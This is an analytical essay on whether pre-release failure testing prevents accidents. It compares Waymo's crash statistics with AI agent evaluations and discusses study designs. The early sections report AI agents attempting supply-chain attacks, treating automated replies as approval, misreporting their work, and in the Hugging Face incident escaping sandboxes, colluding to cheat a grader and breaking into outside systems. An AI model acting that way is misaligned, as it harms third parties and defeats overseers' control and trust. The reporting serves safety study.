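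These percentages don't measure how often Astra would do this for ordinary users. AISI had switched off the safeguards that are supposed to block such attacks, and said the main limitation was that the model may have detected the simulation. Astra also often asked for permission and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this reply as approval, whereas a real supervisor might have refused. However, Astra still occasionally carried out attacks after AISI rewrote the instructions to make the limits explicit.

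OpenAI's own tests ranked the two models in the opposite order. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes OpenAI's finding that Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. The two sets of tests used different tasks, so both results may be correct. A developer who ran only one set could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about which model was safer.

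Socket also reports that the safety document OpenAI published with Astra described independent tests in which the model attempted simulated supply-chain attacks. OpenAI therefore knew about this kind of failure early enough to release the model with safeguards meant to block it. Whether the tests prevented any accidents depends on how well those safeguards work. AISI thinks sandboxing and monitoring may also be needed.

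Tests had a clearer effect on GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October. In late September the company cancelled the release because, in internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorised task without asking (Rai (2026), *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model was also less likely than its predecessor to give up on difficult work. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, found it difficult to balance persistence against staying within limits. The ACAS X designers faced a similar trade-off between warning earlier and avoiding unnecessary warnings.

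OpenAI's reported cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra's release is the best example here of a developer acting on a failure before the public was exposed to it. Nobody can count the accidents this prevented, because the model never went into public use. OpenAI also hadn't fixed the failure when it cancelled the release. It planned to look for the cause and keep using the same base model for later versions, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. If the retraining just teaches the model to behave well on the tests, the cancellation will only have delayed the problem.

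Outside testers can also find faults that a developer has missed. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how a US government team, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found two security holes in ChatGPT Agent in 2025. The team first thought the holes were useless to an attacker, but it then combined them with a method of hijacking the agent, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. Testers who examined each hole separately might well have dismissed both. ChatGPT Agent was already public when the team found the holes.

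### The Hugging Face incident

Cancelling a release protects the public only if the model can't do harm during development. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its agents' ability to find and exploit security flaws, the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI says an internal research model was mainly responsible. The agents were running with reduced safeguards. They communicated through channels they weren't supposed to use, got past the barriers around the test and gained access to the internet and other organisations' systems.

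OpenAI let three outside investigators examine what had happened, two from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). In a summary, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes had used an unsanctioned message board. Within four hours the agents had developed a way to cheat on the test, and they then worked together for days to get the scoring program to accept it.

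The formula for rare failures assumes that each task is independent, but these agents shared what they learned. If one agent in 1,000 finds a way round a barrier and shares it with the others, far more than one in 1,000 could get through, and testing each agent alone wouldn't reveal this.

According to OpenAI's technical report, its agents used shared software to communicate in unexpected ways in May and compromised it in early July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. One of the investigators nevertheless titled her article *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. The scale of the cooperation may have been hard to predict, but OpenAI already had evidence that its agents could get round their restrictions, and acting on that evidence was more urgent than building a better simulation.

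Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and five days later OpenAI said that its models were behind it (The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). OpenAI says it then paused some of its training for two weeks while it strengthened isolation and monitoring, and on 28 August restarted a large training run it had held back for longer.

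The repairs were incomplete. On 20 September, an agent that was supposed to be working offline during training got past the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI then paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had added further precautions.

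Other testers had similar problems. Anthropic disclosed in July that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems after a mistake left a test environment connected to the internet. AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times, and in ten of them an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took some.

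These incidents are also evidence that the attacks in AISI's later simulations were not just a product of the simulation. AISI considers past incidents valuable for assessing new models. But it says that finding kinds of failure no earlier model has shown is an urgent and unsolved problem, which is essentially Koopman's worry about robotaxis.

### Counting failures without miles

A robotaxi company can divide its crashes by the miles its cars drive, but developers of AI agents have no agreed equivalent to miles. They could count conversations, tasks, tool calls or hours of work, and the choice can affect whether the failure rate appears to rise or fall.

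Suppose an agent takes one unauthorised action per 30,000 tool calls on average. If a typical task needs 300 calls, about 1% of tasks will include such an action. If people start giving it tasks that need 3,000 calls, the share rises to about 9.5%, even though the rate per call hasn't changed. A company that reported failures per task would therefore appear to have a worse agent.

There is also no agreed way to count the failures. The Hugging Face break-in could count as one incident or as one for each agent that took part. Posting a user's picture on a public website and breaking into a health database are both unauthorised actions, but they do very different amounts of harm. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents and hazards. One entry covers the release of GPT-6 Astra (OECD's *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns*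 (2026)). Another covers both the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks and complaints that it gave too little credit to earlier mathematicians (OECD's *OpenAI Gpt-6 Astra Raises Concerns Over Academic Integrity and Cybersecurity Risks* (2026)). The monitor is useful for finding cases, but the number of entries can't be used as a count of accidents.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release*, the paper on OpenAI's simulated conversations, proposes that developers treat safety tests as forecasts and publish scorecards after release. Its rate per 100,000 turns makes results comparable for chat, but a single turn can be a one-line answer or hours of work by an agent. Outsiders can do part of this forecasting with public data, though less accurately. When Williams and colleagues replaced OpenAI's private data with public conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor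 of 1.75 to 2.44. They haven't shown that public data would work as well for agents.

METR wants independent investigators to examine serious incidents, somewhat as the NTSB does for transport. They would determine which models and safeguards were involved, whether particular training had encouraged the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned fix would address the cause (The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). This would help engineers learn from each failure, but calculating an accident rate would also require developers to report how much their agents are used. Without that figure, the run of incidents in 2026 could mean that agents became more dangerous, that people used them more, or that testers began looking harder.

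## Whether accident rates have fallen, and why

Exposure is easier to measure for robotaxis than for AI agents, and Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody behind the wheel, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes with those that human drivers would have had over the same distance:

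| Worst outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The intervals in the table are based on the crash counts that Waymo's figures imply. Its cars had three crashes with a serious injury or death where human drivers would have had about 58, and 183 crashes with any injury where human drivers would have had about 1,024. The intervals account for chance variation in Waymo's count but treat the human benchmark as exact, so an error in the benchmark could move the result outside them.

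### How Waymo built its benchmark

Waymo starts with police records of crashes and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles and excludes freeways, where its own mileage is still small. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

The benchmark is a rate per vehicle, because a police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles on average. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each car has crashed once in 100 miles. Most robotaxi crashes involve only one of the company's cars, so the rate per vehicle is the fair comparison.

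Waymo also gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, since dense parts of a city have more crashes per mile. It can't adjust for the time of day, because the official mileage figures are annual averages.

The largest correction is for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, whereas Waymo has to report every crash in which anyone claims to have been hurt. If police records include the other 68%, the correction multiplies the human injury rate by 1/0.68, or about 1.47. Without it, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6 and the reduction from 82% to 74%. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, so those two benchmarks probably understate human crash rates.

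The comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, because police records omit vehicles that made no contact. If a robotaxi stops in an odd place and two drivers collide while avoiding it, their cars can count towards the human crash rate, but the crash does not count towards Waymo's.

### An insurers' institute does its own count

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, removed the robotaxi crashes that people would not normally report, instead of adding unreported human crashes. The researchers read the descriptions that companies had filed with NHTSA and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police, ignoring damage to expensive sensors. Of 736 crashes from July 2021 to December 2024, they judged 80 reportable and 79 possibly reportable,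 and counted both groups.

Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 per million, again excluding freeways, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower (interval 60% to 75%). For crashes with injuries, Waymo's rate was 0.28 and the human rate was 1.49, a reduction of 81% (interval 68% to 89%). Waymo's injury count omits seven crashes in which the severity of any injuries was unknown. Including them would make the reduction about 72%.

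The estimated reduction depends heavily on the researchers' judgement of which crashes people would report. Counting only the 25 Waymo crashes they were sure about would raise the overall reduction from 68% to 88%. Teoh and colleagues consider their method conservative, partly because the police were involved in only 68% of the crashes they classed as reportable. But the police were also involved in 16% of the crashes they classed as not reportable, a much larger group. These percentages imply police involvement in about 180 of the 736 crashes, more than the 159 they counted. If the same percentages hold for Waymo's driverless cars, using police involvement as the test would lower the reduction to about 59%.

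The IIHS figure of 68% includes many minor crashes, such as a car running into a stationary robotaxi, while Waymo's highest figure, 95%, covers only the worst injuries. For injury crashes, IIHS and Waymo report almost the same reduction.

The two sources still disagree about individual cities:

| City | Waymo: reduction in injury crashes | IIHS: reduction in police-reportable crashes | Waymo's human injury rate, without the reporting correction | IIHS human injury rate |
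|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 71% | 76% | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Los Angeles | 65% | 71% | 1.69 | 1.73 |
| San Francisco | 90% | 35% | 4.56 | 1.27 |
| Austin | 84% | 3% higher | 2.21 | 1.42 |

The Austin result from Teoh and colleagues at IIHS rests on two crashes in about 555,000 miles, so we can learn almost nothing from it. San Francisco matters more, because Waymo's estimate of the injury rate for human drivers there is about 3.6 times as high as the IIHS estimate, while the two nearly match in Phoenix and Los Angeles. IIHS used the whole San Francisco urban area, including Oakland, but Waymo's cars drove mostly in the city itself during those years.

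Waymo's local benchmark comes closer to measuring what would have happened if people had driven the same miles. But it makes the overall result depend heavily on San Francisco, which accounts for nearly 60% of the 841 injury crashes that Waymo calculates its cars avoided. If we replace Waymo's San Francisco benchmark with the IIHS rate, and make the same allowance for unreported crashes, the overall reduction in injury crashes falls from 82% to about 71%.

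### Empty cars and company records

A crash involving an empty car puts fewer people at risk of injury. In the IIHS study, 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes involved an empty car. Six of these injured or may have injured someone, compared with 15 of the 33 crashes with passengers. If the crashes of empty cars had caused injuries as often as the others, there would have been about 29 injury crashes instead of 21, and the reduction would have been 61% instead of 72%.

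Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, examined the same question for every company that files these reports. Among fairly severe crashes, 28% of those involving driverless cars injured somebody, compared with 66% of those involving human drivers. The share was 44% for driverless cars with passengers, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. These figures concern injuries per crash, so they do not mean that 42% of Waymo's advantage per mile disappears.

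Waymo has a good reply. Crashes with an airbag deployment are also 82% less frequent than the benchmark, and empty cars can't explain that, because the airbags in Waymo's cars inflate whether or not anyone is inside. Empty cars also do spare people from injury, unless the empty trips add traffic that wouldn't otherwise exist.

IIHS and Waymo both depend on Waymo's mileage and on crash descriptions written by the companies involved, which is a harder problem to overcome. Jang had a language model read those descriptions and decide which vehicle had struck the other. The recorded contact points showed that the automated car was the striking vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model's answer matched this in only seven. Jang attributes the difference to how the companies wrote the descriptions. The wording may also sway human readers, which would affect judgements about who caused a crash more than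 counts of injuries or airbag deployments.

None of these objections comes close to eliminating the gap with human drivers, but they are reason to treat the 82% and 95% figures as approximate.

### Whether the rate is still falling

Waymo's accident rate could be well below the human rate without falling. Its advantage over human drivers in injury crashes has hardly changed. The published version of Kusano (2023), *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks*, found an injury-crash rate 80% below the human rate over the first 7.1 million driverless miles. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) put the difference at 82% over 170 million miles, and it was still 82% at 271 million. The earliest figure isn't strictly comparable, because in autumn 2024 Waymo changed how it identifies injury crashes (Waymo, 2025).

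The reduction in serious crashes grew from 92% at 170 million miles to 95% at 271 million. Both figures imply about three serious crashes, so the cars apparently drove another 100 million miles without having another. At the earlier rate, they would have had an average of 1.8 over that distance, with about a 17% chance of having none. The result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of improvement.

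The IIHS figures by year have the same problem. Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes fell from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024, but there were only 16 crashes in 2023, so the difference could easily be luck. Teoh and colleagues conclude that Waymo has maintained its level of safety while expanding. That is an achievement, since new areas bring new kinds of failure, but it doesn't mean the accident rate has fallen.

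Waymo combines the results from all its software versions in one total, which would hide a bad release. Suppose a new version doubled the injury rate for 20 million miles, which Waymo would drive in about five weeks at the pace it reported in March 2026. That version would cause about 13 extra injury crashes, but the published reduction would fall only from 82% to 81%.

### Other reasons for a low rate

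Comparing the crash rate of Waymo's cars with that of human drivers can't show whether anticipating failures prevents accidents. We would need to know how often the cars would have crashed if Waymo had released them without looking for failures first.

Automatic emergency braking is easier to assess because cars are on the road both with and without it. Waymo cites a reduction of about 50% in crashes where a car hits the one ahead. If a simulation had forecast 70% before the system went on sale, the forecast would have been 20 percentage points too high. Nobody can measure the effect of Waymo's simulated testing this way, because every Waymo car runs software that has been through it. Waymo's low accident rate could also be due to anything else that distinguishes a robotaxi from an ordinary driver.

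The most obvious difference from human drivers is that the software doesn't get drunk, tired or distracted. IIHS president David Harkey mentions all three in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The types of crash fit this explanation. Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, but other vehicles ran into them only 40% less often, and that smaller difference could be due to chance. Other companies' cars show a similar pattern. In fairly severe rear-end crashes, Jang found that about one automated car struck another vehicle for every eight that were struck. Excluding the dominant operator, the ratio was about one to seven, although that estimate is very uncertain. If companies with different testing programmes all have this advantage, it is probably due in large part to the software's constant attention.

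Constant attention alone doesn't make a driver safe, though. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared robotaxis with human-driven Uber cars in San Francisco. Waymo's driverless cars crashed less often per mile than the Uber cars, while Cruise's crashed considerably more often. Neither company's software gets drunk or sleepy, so the difference suggests that software quality matters too, although the comparison covered only about one million miles for Waymo and three-quarters of a million for Cruise. Testing may partly explain why one company's software is better than another's. If so, safety would require both constant attention and careful testing, and it would make little sense to divide the credit between them.

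Better sensors probably help too, because a robotaxi can watch every direction at once and a driver can't. But Cruise's cars also had sensors on all sides, so this doesn't explain the difference between the companies.

Waymo's newer vehicles explain only a little of its lower rate of insurance claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than all human-driven cars, and 86% and 90% fewer than the newest human-driven cars. These figures imply that the newest human-driven cars had only about 14% fewer damage claims and 20% fewer injury claims than the average human-driven car.

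Easier roads could explain more of the gap. Analysts object that Waymo drives only on city roads it has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). In the IIHS study, 48% of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Without mileage for each type of road, we can't tell how much this affects the crash rate, but slower crashes do less harm. Waymo's own benchmark adjusts for neighbourhood, but a robotaxi might still take the quieter of two parallel streets. If engineers keep the cars off a fast road because they foresee trouble there, they are also anticipating failures, without needing a simulator.

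Waymo's figures also measure the combined performance of its cars and the people who assist them remotely. The company says these assistants have helped it expand safely. They may prevent some crashes by helping when the software can't handle a situation, but may cause others by giving bad advice. A crash rate for the whole service can't separate their effect from the software's.

Finally, the early results suggest that Waymo's record is not mainly due to repairs it made after things went wrong on the road. Injury crashes were already about 80% below the benchmark over the first 7.1 million driverless miles, before Waymo had much driverless experience to learn from. So Waymo must have achieved most of its advantage before its cars carried passengers without a driver.

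The low crash rate at launch is the best support in the crash statistics for finding failures early, but it doesn't show that simulation was the cause. Waymo's *First Million Rider-Only Miles* reports that the company had already driven tens of millions of miles on public roads and tens of billions in simulation. For much of the road driving, a trained operator sat behind the wheel and could take over, and engineers could learn from each takeover about a failure that had really happened. The low rate might therefore come from road testing, simulation, or both.

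### Simulated forecasts and road results

A company that could predict its crash rate before release would have evidence that its simulator includes much of what affects crashes. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver.

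We can compare this roughly with the IIHS results. Teoh and colleagues judged that Waymo's car was, or may have been, the main contributor in 10 of its 64 crashes, or 0.20 crashes per million miles. The other 54 crashes amount to 1.08 per million miles. If we assume that each human driver crash has one main contributor and that these crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average, the human rate of 4.06 crashes per million miles splits into about 2.26 as the main contributor and 1.80 as another driver involved.

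| Waymo's role | Crashes avoided in simulation | Reduction on the road | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started the crash | 100% | about 91% | 9 percentage points |
| Had to respond to another driver | 82% | about 40% | 42 percentage points |

In the second row, 18% of the crashes remained in the simulation and about 60% remained on the road. Some of this difference comes from comparing different kinds of crashes. A car waiting at a red light can do little to avoid being hit from behind, and such crashes are common but seldom fatal. The companies' descriptions may also have led the researchers to blame Waymo too rarely, which would make the first row look too good and the second too bad.

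Serious crashes are closer to what Waymo simulated. A two-vehicle crash has one driver in each role, so the average of the two simulated results, 91%, is a reasonable forecast. Waymo reports a 95% reduction in crashes with serious injury or death, and chance could easily explain the difference of four percentage points. But this still compares simulated fatal crashes in one city with actual serious crashes in five.

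Even a perfect match would be limited evidence for the larger claim, because the reconstructions test whether the software avoids crashes that human drivers had. They can't include a mistake that only a robotaxi would make, such as wrongly calculating that it is blocking a school bus.

An earlier study, *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), examined the software's own mistakes over 6.1 million miles with trained operators, using simulation to work out what would have happened if they had not intervened. The Waymo car ran into the vehicle ahead only once, in a simulation where another driver cut in and braked hard, which gives a rate of 0.16 per million miles. In the IIHS study, Waymo's driverless cars had two such crashes in 50 million miles, or 0.04 per million. The simulated rate was about four times as high, but a single simulated crash is compatible with a true rate anywhere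 from 0.004 to 0.9 per million miles, and the IIHS researchers had removed minor bumps that the earlier study would have counted.

In its report on its first million driverless miles, Waymo also cites its crash reconstructions and collision-avoidance tests as evidence of safety. It doesn't use those tests to forecast crashes per mile, so there is no forecast to compare with the actual crash rate. Waymo emphasises that nobody was hurt in those first million miles. At its later rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, the chance of driving a million miles without an injury crash is about 51%, so the absence of injuries was little guide to how safe the cars would be.

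### Few injuries and repeated recalls

Waymo's low injury rate is compatible with its five recalls in a year. Waymo reported no injuries from most of the recalled failures, so these did not add to its count of injury crashes. Its comparison also excludes freeways, where the closed-lane failures happened. If a robotaxi had struck a road crew there, the published 95% reduction would presumably not have changed.

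Most injuries come from more ordinary events. Waymo's benchmark predicts 404 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections over the distance its cars drove, and they had 15. That difference makes up nearly half of all the injury crashes Waymo calculates it avoided. A company can therefore greatly reduce injuries by handling intersections well, even if its cars keep making strange mistakes around floodwater and traffic cones.

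A rare catastrophe may not have happened yet. If a failure killed several road workers once every 300 million miles on roads that the comparison covers, there would be a 40% chance of it not appearing in 271 million miles. If it did appear, the reduction in serious crashes would only fall from 95% to 93%, because Waymo classifies each crash by its worst injury and does not count the victims, so a crash that killed six people would count as one serious crash, the same as a crash that broke somebody's leg.

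There is not yet enough evidence to tell whether Waymo's driverless cars have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. The IIHS study found no fatal crashes in 50 million driverless miles. Human drivers would have had about 1.1 over that distance, so a fleet as dangerous as they are would have had a one-in-three chance of having none. Over 271 million miles, the human rate would produce about six. Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately because it considers its mileage too small for a reliable comparison. Based on the figures it does report, at most three crashes could have been fatal, but a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would still have three or fewer about 15% of the time.

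## What study would show that anticipation reduces accidents

A direct test would run two versions of the same robotaxi on the same streets in the same months, one with the repairs prompted by simulation and hazard analysis and one without them. If the taxis without the repairs had 0.8 injury crashes per million miles and the taxis with them had 0.6, anticipation would have prevented 0.2 injury crashes per million miles. That figure would already include the effects of repairs that didn't work and of new dangers that the repairs created.

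Comparing two versions of the same system removes the differences in sensors and attention that make it hard to compare a robotaxi with a human driver. If both versions drive the same streets in the same months, easier routes or better weather can't explain a difference in accidents. Both versions should also receive every repair that follows a real incident, since the developer would have made those repairs without trying to anticipate failures.

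### Why a developer can't simply withhold repairs

If engineers know that a taxi may drive off with somebody trapped underneath, and they have a repair that works, withholding the repair for an experiment would endanger people who never agreed to take part. It could also be illegal, because manufacturers are legally required to identify safety defects and recall the vehicles in good time, as NHTSA notes in its order on crash reporting.

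The objection is weaker when nobody knows whether a repair helps. A taxi that brakes earlier for uncertain objects will hit fewer of them, but more drivers may run into it from behind. Comparing taxis with and without the change for a few weeks may be the only way to learn which effect is larger. A developer may also have good reason to install an update gradually, because a faulty one that reaches every car at once can do more harm than the original problem.

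Other designs don't require the developer to leave a known danger on the road, but each tests only part of the argument:

| Design | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Staggered release of repairs | Change in the accident rate |
| Failure lists registered before release | Whether the developer foresaw the failures that occurred |
| Planted faults | Share of known faults that a search finds |
| Two independent teams | Number of failures that both teams missed |
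| Replay of real incidents | Whether the earlier simulator could have shown the failure |

### Releasing repairs city by city

In a staggered release, every city eventually gets the repairs, but at different times:

| | January | February | March | April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City A | Old software | Repaired | Repaired | Repaired |
| City B | Old software | Old software | Repaired | Repaired |
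| City C | Old software | Old software | Old software | Repaired |

The crash rates in the cities still waiting for repairs show what would have happened without them. If the rate in city A falls from 0.70 to 0.50 per million miles in February, while the rate in the other two falls from 0.70 to 0.65, the repairs account for about 0.15 of city A's 0.20 drop.

The developer should choose the order at random. If it starts with the city that has just had the most crashes, the rate there will probably fall anyway, because an unusually bad period is usually followed by a more typical one. *Evidence Over Ideology* (2026), a study of traffic restrictions in London, faced this problem because the areas with restrictions had previously had more crashes than 85% to 90% of the comparison areas. The usual correction replaces an area's own crash count with a weighted average of that count and the typical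 count for comparison areas.

A simple before-and-after count is even weaker evidence. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (2025) reports that crashes fell from 18.4 to 15.8 a month, or 14%, after a highway began lowering its speed limits automatically, even though traffic grew by 6.6%. The drop is encouraging, but other changes on the road that year may have contributed to it. A learned program and a rule-based one also shared control of the limits, so we can't tell from the count which of them helped.

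A staggered release can measure the effect of anticipation only if the update leaves out repairs that followed real incidents. The release also has to last long enough. Waymo installed its June 2026 repair for closed lanes in 13 days. At the pace the company reported in March, its whole fleet would drive about 7 million miles in that time and have about five injury crashes, which is far too few to compare.

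### How many miles the comparison needs

If r1 is the crash rate without the repairs and r2 the rate with them, the distance each group has to drive is:

> miles per group ≈ 7.84 × (r1 + r2) / (r1 − r2)²

When crashes are independent, the number in each group has a variance equal to its average. If each group drives M miles, the standard error of the difference between the two crash rates, r1 and r2, is the square root of (r1 + r2) / M. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the 5% significance level, the true difference has to be 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the 5% level plus 0.84 for the 80% chance). Squaring 2.8 gives 7.84.

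Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. A 20% fall would bring that to 0.536, and detecting it would take 7.84 × 1.206 / 0.134², or about 530 million miles per group. Other outcomes and effects give very different distances:

| Fall in the crash rate | Any injury (0.67 per million miles) | Airbag deployed (0.29) | Serious injury or death (0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 billion miles | 5.1 billion | 149 billion |
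| 20% | 530 million | 1.2 billion | 35 billion |
| 50% | 70 million | 160 million | 4.7 billion |

The last column is approximate because Waymo rounds the serious-injury rate to 0.01.

To detect a 20% fall in injury crashes, the cars with the repairs and the cars without them would have to drive more than a billion miles in total, or about five years at Waymo's March 2026 pace. The software would change many times before the study ended. A larger fleet would finish sooner, but about as many people would get hurt, because the study needs about 350 injury crashes among the cars without the repairs, whatever the starting crash rate.

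One repair will seldom change the injury crash rate enough to measure. If a failure mode causes 1% of injury crashes, even a perfect repair lowers the rate by only 1%, and detecting that would take about 230 billion miles of driving in each group compared. A realistic study would have to test a large set of repairs together.

The formula also assumes that the groups differ only in their software. Waymo's injury rate is 0.52 per million miles in Austin and 0.86 in Los Angeles, a larger difference than most sets of repairs could produce. A developer could avoid this problem by randomly choosing which cars in each city get the update first.

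Sample size is less of an obstacle for chatbots because they handle so many conversations. Detecting a 20% fall in how often GPT-5.4 misused its browser as a calculator, for example, would take only about a million turns per group. That result would show that a repair worked, but not necessarily that it reduced accidents, because this kind of misuse seldom amounts to one.

### Near misses and other substitutes for accidents

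A study could be much shorter if it counted events more frequent than injury crashes, such as hard braking. If taxis brake hard 100 times as often as they have injury crashes, about 5 million miles per group would be enough to detect a 20% fall in hard braking. But less hard braking does not necessarily mean fewer injuries. The one-second braking delay in Uber's software would have reduced how often the company's cars braked hard, but it left the car less time to slow down in Tempe.

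California has already abandoned one substitute measure, the number of disengagements, or times a car left autonomous mode during testing. Developers used to have to report disengagements, but the California DMV dropped the requirement because the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights", according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*. The count included routine and precautionary interventions, so a company whose test drivers took over early could look worse than a reckless one.

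Before relying on a substitute for accident counts, such as hard braking, researchers would need to show in several cities that software versions with fewer of these events also have fewer accidents per mile. They would also need examples of repairs that reduced both. Heavy traffic causes both hard braking and crashes, so the two may rise and fall together even if making a car brake more gently doesn't prevent crashes. Researchers should repeat the check once engineers start trying to improve the substitute measure. All this could take hundreds of millions of miles of driving, but a substitute that passed could speed up many later studies.

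Near misses are more clearly useful as starting points for finding failures. Naziri and Stocco (2025), in *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, looked for near misses in simulated drives and tried small variations of each one. They found about 129% more failures than a random search and 38% more than an existing failure predictor. Because the tests were simulated, they don't show that near misses on real roads predict real accidents.

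Press reports are a poor substitute for collision records. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) compared press reports of self-driving car incidents in the six months before and after 17 events, including fatal crashes and new regulations. None of the changes was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Reports rose after Cruise's suspension because press coverage increased, even though California's records show that the company's collisions fell almost to zero.

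### Registering failures before release

Before each release, a developer could give a regulator a dated list of the failures it expects. Each entry would describe the conditions, the unsafe behaviour, the expected frequency and any repair. After a year, independent judges would compare the list with what happened on the road.

The judges would need strict rules, because a developer could otherwise claim to have foreseen everything by writing "the car may hit something". *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* offers a practical test, in which a failure can count as new if the developer's existing safeguards would not address it. The judges should also ask whether an entry was specific enough to guide a repair, so that a developer still gets credit for foreseeing a failure it chose not to fix.

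Successful repairs prevent incidents that would have matched the list, so a low score would not prove that anticipation had failed. But developers never repair everything, and the failures they leave unrepaired can be used to check their forecasts. If these failures occur about as often as the developer forecast, its forecasts for the repaired failures are more believable and can be used to estimate how many accidents it prevented. If they occur a tenth as often, most of the accidents the developer claims to have prevented would probably never have happened. The check is imperfect because engineers tend to repair the most dangerous failures first, so the repaired and unrepaired failures differ.

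Companies have a reason to resist, because a list of known but unrepaired dangers would help anyone suing them. They might respond by searching less or writing less down. Sealing the list until the scoring date would not fully solve this, since a court might still order its release.

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI came closest to this design when they forecast how often GPT-5.4 would show 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They registered three hypotheses in advance. Their forecasts were no more accurate than assuming no change, but slightly more accurate than forecasts based on OpenAI's usual difficult prompts. The third hypothesis was that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would appear in more than about 0.003% of ChatGPT traffic, and an automated audit found none. The researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the results, but after the model's release they had changed the method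 used to make them. They counted misbehaviour rather than accidents, and OpenAI did the scoring itself.

Hospitals have compared lists of possible failures with incident reports, but the lists were not true forecasts. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* (Gilmore and Rowbottom, 2021) found a slightly better match than Shebl and colleagues did. At a British cancer centre, a list of 36 failure modes covered 25 of 38 radiotherapy incidents. Nine of the 13 it missed were delays or appointment problems. But the centre was already giving this treatment when the team wrote the list, so team members may have remembered some of the incidents.

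### Planting faults

Someone outside the test team can measure how good a search is by hiding known faults in a copy of the software that never leaves the simulator. If the team finds 35 of 50 planted faults, its estimated detection rate is 70%, with a 95% interval of about 55% to 82%. If it also finds 14 faults that nobody planted, there were probably about 20 such faults in total, and the team missed about six.

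In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation, and to avoid admitting it. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs when the investigator could only chat with the model, and in 58.0% when it also had the best additional tool. The investigator was not penalised for wrong guesses, whereas a real developer would have to investigate them.

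The detection rate depended heavily on the fault. Using chat alone, the investigator identified a hidden concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but excessive deference to users in only 17 of 64. With the best tool, the investigator succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions. The tool helped much less with models that had learned from examples.

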